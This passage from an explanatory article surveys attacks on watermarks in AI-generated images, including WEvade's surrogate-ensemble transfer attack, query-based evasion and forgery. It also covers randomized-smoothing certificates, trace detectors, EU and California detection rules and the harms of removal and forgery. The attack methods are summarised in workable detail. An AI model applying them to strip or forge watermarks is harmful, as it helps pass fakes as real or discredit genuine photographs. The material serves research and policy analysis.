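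The attacker trains each surrogate on a different random sample of the same image collection, so that the surrogates do not all share the same quirks. For a watermarked image x_w and m surrogate decoders S_1 to S_m, the ideal attack is

minimise ‖δ‖∞ subject to S_i(x_w + δ) = t_i for every i from 1 to m

Here t_i is the string the attacker wants surrogate i to output. Satisfying every condition exactly is too hard, so the attack limits the perturbation size, reduces the average distance between the decoded strings and their targets, and stops when enough bits match on average.

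Hu and colleagues tried random targets, as in WEvade-W-II, but got better results by setting each t_i to the inverse of the bits that surrogate decoded from the unattacked image. Some bits are easier to flip than others, and with inverted targets the attack can flip the easy ones first. Flipping every bit would fail against a double-tail detector, for the reason given in Theorem 1, but stopping early avoids this. With a very strict stopping rule, adding surrogates first raised the evasion rate and then lowered it.

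The attack also has to optimize a single perturbation against all the surrogates at once. Hu and colleagues tried attacking each surrogate separately and taking the mean or median of the perturbations, but the results did not evade the real detector. A perturbation that works on one decoder may exploit a flaw that no other decoder has, so one that works on 100 at once is more likely to damage features that the real decoder also uses.

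This explains how the attack can succeed even though separately trained decoders output different bits. The changes that flip the surrogate decoders' bits only have to flip some of the real decoder's bits as well.

Hu and colleagues quantify this directly in their theory. Let a be the probability that the real decoder reads a given bit correctly before the attack, and p the probability that the attack flips that bit. After the attack, the probability that the bit matches w is between a − p and 1 − |a + p − 1|. If a is 0.98 and p is 0.5, the range is 0.48 to 0.52, and an image whose bits all behave like this will probably evade detection. Unlike Theorem 4, this analysis uses probabilities for the attacked images themselves. The researchers estimated these by running the real decoder on 1,000 test images, which an attacker without the decoder could not do. The measured accuracies mostly fell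 within the predicted range.

In the main experiments, the surrogates were HiDDeN models with 30-bit watermarks, trained on DALL-E 2 images. The targets were HiDDeN models trained on Stable Diffusion or Midjourney images, with two network designs and watermarks of 20, 30 or 64 bits. With 100 surrogates, the attack evaded the double-tail detector more than 85% of the time in every case, at an average perturbation below 0.25. Some targets were much easier to attack. For example, against the simpler network with 30-bit watermarks, the attack succeeded 100% of the time with 40 surrogates and a perturbation of 0.09. WEvade-B-S did far worse in Hu and colleagues' experiments, even though its single surrogate had the same network design as the target.

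A perturbation of 0.25 is about 64 levels out of 255. This is roughly eight times the 0.032 that WEvade-B-Q needed, but the figures are not directly comparable because Hu and colleagues attacked decoders with adversarial training, while the 0.032 is for a decoder without it. The average similarity between the attacked and watermarked images, measured by SSIM, was above 0.92 with a perturbation limit of 0.25 and above 0.97 with a limit of 0.1. Hu and colleagues consider the image quality well preserved, but a change of 64 levels could be visible in places, so the claim that nobody would notice is weaker here than for the white-box attack.

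Training the surrogates takes a lot of computation, but the attacker does it only once. Attacking each image then takes about three minutes on a single graphics processor, and limits on detector queries don't affect the attack.

A second experiment used equal numbers of HiDDeN and StegaStamp surrogates. StegaStamp is a scheme designed to survive printing and photographing. The attack evaded detection more than 77% of the time against each of five targets: HiDDeN, StegaStamp, Stable Signature, and versions of HiDDeN and StegaStamp with randomized smoothing.

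These five are less varied than they look, because two use the same methods as the surrogates, two more are smoothed versions of those, and Stable Signature takes its decoder from HiDDeN training. With more surrogates, the attack also worked on the hand-designed method behind Stable Diffusion's watermark, but ordinary compression already defeats that method. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how well the attack would work against a scheme unlike any the attacker has used as a surrogate. They suggest that providers could develop such schemes and keep them secret, which would help only until someone leaked the design or worked it out.

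## Defences, forged watermarks and rules that call for public detectors

Adversarial training offers no guarantee against new attacks. *Certifiably Robust Image Watermark* (Jiang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) proposed a defence with a proof of robustness. It uses randomized smoothing, a technique already used for image classifiers. The detector decodes many noisy copies of an image and combines the results.

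### The median over noisy copies

WEvade finds a small change that exploits the decoder's flaws around one particular image. Adding much larger random noise to copies of the image makes each copy differ from it in a different way, so the attacker has to fool the decoder on about half of the copies at once.

Jiang and colleagues tried three ways of combining the copies, and the one they call regression smoothing worked best. The detector computes the bitwise accuracy of every noisy copy and takes the median:

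smoothed accuracy = median of BA(D(x + e), w)

Here x is the image and e is noise drawn independently for each pixel value from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The detector flags the image if the median is at least τ.

The guarantee concerns perturbations whose ℓ2 size is less than some radius R. (The ℓ2 size is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values.) Such a perturbation shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by less than R. If Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, this shift can raise the probability of any event from p to at most

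Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) + R/σ )

Take the event that a noisy copy has an accuracy of y or less. If its probability before the attack is at most Φ(−R/σ), its probability afterwards is at most Φ(0), which is 0.5, so the median cannot fall below y. The same argument works in the other direction. Theorem 3 of the 2024 paper therefore gives two bounds on the smoothed accuracy after any attack of this size:

lower bound = the Φ(−R/σ) quantile of the noisy copies' accuracies

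upper bound = the Φ(R/σ) quantile

For example, when R equals σ, the bounds are roughly the 16th and 84th percentiles. If 85% of the noisy copies of a watermarked image score τ or more, no perturbation smaller than σ can bring the median below τ. This holds even if the attacker has full knowledge of the decoder, the watermark w and the smoothing.

A majority vote on each bit gives a weaker guarantee than the median, because its bound has to assume that one perturbation can flip all the vulnerable bits at once. The median accounts for which bits fail together.

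Smoothing also keeps the false positive rate to at most twice its ordinary value. For a random w, the expected share of an unmarked image's noisy copies that reach the threshold equals the ordinary rate, so the chance that at least half of them reach it is at most double that rate.

### How small the guaranteed change is

The detector has to estimate these quantiles from a finite number of copies. The main experiments used σ = 0.1, 10,000 copies and a confidence level of 99.9%. Even if all 10,000 copies score perfectly, the upper bound on their failure rate is still about 7 in 10,000. Since Φ(−3.2) is about 0.0007, the largest radius the detector can certify is about 3.2σ, or 0.32.

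WEvade's perturbations can be far larger than that. Changing all 49,152 values of a 128 × 128 colour image by 0.03, close to the average perturbation that WEvade-B-Q needed with very few queries, gives an ℓ2 size of

0.03 × √49,152 ≈ 6.7

This is about 20 times the largest certifiable radius. It is the maximum for a perturbation with an ℓ∞ size of 0.03, since an attack may change many values by less. But changing 114 of the 49,152 values by 0.03 is enough to exceed 0.32.

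These figures assume pixel values from 0 to 1, but the 2024 paper does not state its scale. If its values run from −1 to 1, as they do in the transfer-attack experiments, the same visible change has a maximum ℓ2 size of 13.3 and the gap is twice as wide. Even on the 0-to-1 scale, where the gap is smaller, a perturbation of 0.32 spread evenly over the image changes each value by less than half of one step on the 255-step pixel scale.

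Even a million copies would raise the limit only to about 0.43. Raising σ increases the limit in proportion, but the decoder then misreads more of the noisy copies. Jiang and colleagues found that the guarantee was weaker when σ was either too small or too large. Training the encoder and decoder on noisy images made the guarantee much stronger for watermarked images. Decoding each image 10,000 times also takes a lot of computation. When the researchers tested actual attacks, they used only 100 copies, for which the largest certifiable radius would be about 0.15.

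Smoothing can still help against attacks outside the guarantee. Jiang and colleagues tested it on HiDDeN with 30-bit watermarks, using images from Stable Diffusion, Midjourney and DALL-E. As JPEG quality fell from 99 to 20, the share of watermarked Stable Diffusion images that the ordinary detector missed rose to 25%, while the smoothed detector missed almost none. With the same number of queries, WEvade-B-Q needed larger perturbations to evade the smoothed detector. That detector also missed fewer images under larger white-box perturbations, including those from an attack that imitated the smoothing.

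These defences don't stop an attacker who accepts a larger change to the image. The transfer attack usually evaded smoothed detectors too, which Hu and colleagues attribute to its perturbations exceeding the certified bounds.

### Forging a watermark

The upper bound in Theorem 3 protects against forgery, in which an attacker alters an unmarked image until the detector flags it. If the upper bound for an unmarked image is below τ, no perturbation smaller than R can forge the watermark. The 2023 paper did not test forgery, but the 2024 paper adapted WEvade's white-box and black-box attacks to it.

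The white-box version replaces WEvade-W-II's random target with the provider's own watermark:

minimise loss( D(I + δ), w ) subject to a limit on the size of δ

Here I is an unmarked image. Unlike removal, forgery requires the attacker to know w. In the experiments, the attacker is assumed to know it. This assumption is not very demanding, because anyone with the decoder can run it on one of the provider's images and read most of w.

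The black-box version needs at least one watermarked image to start from. It moves that image towards the unmarked photograph, just as WEvade-B-Q moves a damaged image towards the original, and makes sure the detector still flags it.

JPEG compression never produced a forgery. The black-box attack succeeded against the ordinary detector at τ = 0.83 but failed against the smoothed one. Jiang and colleagues lowered τ to 0.63 to compare perturbation sizes, and the smoothed detector again required larger changes. However, about one unmarked image in ten would match at least 19 of the 30 bits by chance, so no provider would use that threshold. The failure at 0.83 is better evidence that smoothing makes forgery harder, although it comes from only one method of attack.

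### A proof against batches of queries

Another defence hides from the attacker which changes would work. Lee and Chang do this for watermarks in diffusion models, which turn a list of random starting numbers into a picture. The provider encodes the watermark in the signs of those numbers. To check an image, the detector runs the generator approximately backwards and reads the signs of the numbers it recovers.

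An earlier defence disguised the signs with the same secret rotation for every image. Lee and Chang showed that an attacker with access to the detector can defeat it. The attacker adds random noise to a watermarked sample many times, sends all the versions to the detector in one batch, and works out the rotation from the ones that evade detection. Their experiment on lists of 16,384 numbers, the length that Stable Diffusion 2.1 uses, took about 268 million queries. But an attacker who succeeds once can use the result on every later image.

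The new scheme divides the starting numbers into two halves. The first half carries a random code under a long-term secret rotation. The second half has an additional rotation that the provider derives from that code, so it changes with every image. The detector tolerates fewer errors in the second half, so noise breaks that half first. The attacker can then learn almost nothing about the long-term secret from the detector's output.

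Lee and Chang prove that an attacker with a perturbation budget of ε has at most a negligible advantage over someone who adds random noise of size √2 × ε. The factor of √2 arises because the attacker may learn which directions belong to each half and put the whole budget into one half. With d directions, the average squared change per direction in that half is then ε²/(d/2) = 2ε²/d, the same as for random noise of size √2 × ε over all d.

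The proof assumes that the scheme's cryptographic components are secure and that the error limits of the two halves are far enough apart. It measures perturbations in the starting numbers rather than in pixels, and it doesn't cover attacks that exploit the detector's imperfect reconstruction of those numbers. In Lee and Chang's experiments on some of these attacks, the watermark survived redrawing by another generator at three strengths, and the detector found it in 93% of Stable Diffusion 2.1 images after JPEG compression at quality 50. The guarantee is also not absolute, since enough random noise removes any watermark of this kind.

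More importantly for WEvade, Lee and Chang's proof assumes that the attacker sends all queries before seeing the target image. WEvade-B-Q queries the detector about the target itself and uses each round of answers to plan the next. Lee and Chang leave such adaptive attacks to future work, but expect that an adaptive attack with enough queries could probably recover the long-term secret as well. For now, they list query limits, slow responses and software that recognises a series of related queries as practical obstacles.

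Those obstacles would hinder an attack that needs millions of queries more than one that needs a few hundred. Within a round of WEvade-B-Q, the attacker can also send all the queries that test tiny random changes at the same time, from several accounts if necessary.

### Traces that removal leaves behind

A platform could also look for signs that someone has removed a watermark. Goonatilake and Ateniese (2026), in *Removing the Watermark Is Not Enough*, point out that the attacker wants the image to pass as ordinary, and fails if the removal is recognisable. For each of six published attacks, they trained a neural network to distinguish the attack's outputs from ordinary images. With a target of wrongly flagging 1% of ordinary images, every network detected at least 99% of its attack's outputs.

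A single network trained on all six attacks together had an AUROC of 0.9976, meaning it gave a random attacked image a higher score than a random ordinary one 99.76% of the time. In a separate test of 750 outputs from five of the attacks, only one image lost its watermark, stayed close to the original and went undetected by the network trained on the attack that produced it.

It is unclear whether WEvade would leave such traces. It was not among the six attacks, and five of those redraw at least part of the picture with an image generator, which WEvade does not do. Each network was also trained on outputs of the attack it was meant to detect, so the results do not show that it would detect an unfamiliar one.

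A false positive rate of 1% is also a hundred times the limit that the WEvade experiments set for watermark detectors. At 0.1%, the combined network detected 82% of the attacked images. Ordinary editing can hide the traces too. After JPEG compression, the network for one of the attacks detected 70% of that attack's outputs at the 1% rate.

The trace detectors are neural networks, so gradient attacks work on them as they do on watermark decoders. When Goonatilake and Ateniese attacked one of their own detectors this way, 99.97% of the images evaded it. A newly trained network then separated those images from ordinary ones perfectly, but a platform can retrain only after it has collected examples of the new attack. The researchers also proved that, in an idealised model, a watermark can be removed without a trace, though nobody yet knows how to do this with a real image generator.

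### What the rules require

Governments have begun to require both marking and detection. The EU AI Act's transparency duties apply from 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026). The Code of Practice, published on 10 June, is voluntary. Once the Commission and the AI Board approve it as adequate, companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the Act.

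The Code's section for providers covers machine-readable marks and how to detect them. The law firm PLMJ lists digitally signed metadata and a hidden, hard-to-remove watermark among the options. Providers may also keep logs or fingerprints, which are compact summaries of generated files for later comparison, but these alone do not meet the Act's requirements for effectiveness, interoperability, robustness and reliability. Signatories must also forbid users to remove metadata from generated content, according to the news-industry standards body IPTC (2026).

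WEvade is a reason to define "robustness" carefully, because a watermark can pass a test of ordinary edits and still fail against an attacker.

California's rules are more specific about detectors. The California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* applies to providers whose generative AI systems have more than a million monthly users. They must offer a free tool that lets people check whether the provider's system created or altered an image, video or audio recording. This requirement took effect on 2 August 2026, according to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026). State authorities can seek civil penalties, but individuals cannot sue under the law. Large online platforms take on separate duties in 2027.

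In the California State Senate's *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026), the chairs of the European working group on marking and detection say that the Californian law helped them define their own rules and that the two are aligned.

### Who should be able to use a detector

A public detector lets a journalist or a voter check an image without relying on a platform's label. It also gives an attacker the yes-or-no answers that WEvade-B-Q needs. Closing the detector keeps those answers from attackers, but it also keeps the public from using the detector. It doesn't stop the transfer attack, which needs no queries.

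Limiting the number of queries per account would barely affect most people, because someone checking a suspicious photograph needs one answer, or a few if they also want to try a cropped copy. The limit would hinder WEvade-B-Q, which needs dozens or hundreds of answers about nearly identical images, but a patient attacker could get around it by waiting or opening more accounts.

In Google's own account of SynthID, Gowal and colleagues consider perfect security impossible and aim to make important attacks as difficult and expensive as they can. Since Google keeps SynthID's models private, they concentrate on making black-box attacks impractical at scale, which they regard as more achievable than stopping a determined attacker with white-box access. When they wrote in 2025, only trusted testers could use the verification service, which is now open to everyone.

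A provider can update its decoder whenever a new attack appears, but it cannot replace the watermarks in images that are already in circulation. The updated decoder must still recognise those watermarks, so any weaknesses in them remain.

Cao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MARKNULL*, report that their removal attacks had a 100% success rate against SynthID's image watermark.

### Fakes that pass and photographs that people dismiss

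Removal and forgery cause different kinds of harm. Removing a watermark can let a fake pass as real. For example, a platform that relies on the watermark will show a generated picture of a politician without a label. People have little reason to treat a missing watermark as proof that an image is genuine, because anyone can generate images with open-source software that adds no watermark. Removal does the most harm if they do so anyway.

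Forging a watermark can make people dismiss a real image as fake. Someone who appears in an embarrassing photograph could add a watermark to a copy and then invite reporters to check it with the provider's official tool. A positive result would be persuasive because chance matches are rare, and a public detector would make the false claim easier to spread. If the provider's software also edits uploaded photographs and watermarks the results, the forger may not need an attack, because a trivial edit would give the real picture a genuine watermark.

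Gowal and colleagues suggest a second check against forgery. The provider stores a fingerprint of each image it generates, and the detector reports a match only if it finds the right watermark and the image's fingerprint is similar to a stored one. A photograph with a forged watermark would normally fail the fingerprint check. But storing fingerprints costs money, and false matches become more common as the collection grows, so the provider would eventually have to delete old fingerprints.

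Despite both kinds of attack, watermarks are still useful for detecting generated images from people who don't try to tamper with the watermark. Someone who posts a generated picture as a joke, or shares one without knowing where it came from, has no reason to run an optimisation against a decoder. Metadata often disappears by accident when people upload or copy a file, whereas a good watermark survives ordinary compression and resizing. Goonatilake and Ateniese also regard watermarks as useful for screening and moderation against less capable attackers.

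How long unskilled users stay in that group depends partly on the tools available to them. Hu and colleagues have published the code for their transfer attack, and Lee and Chang report that a popular open-source project already approximates SynthID's detector.
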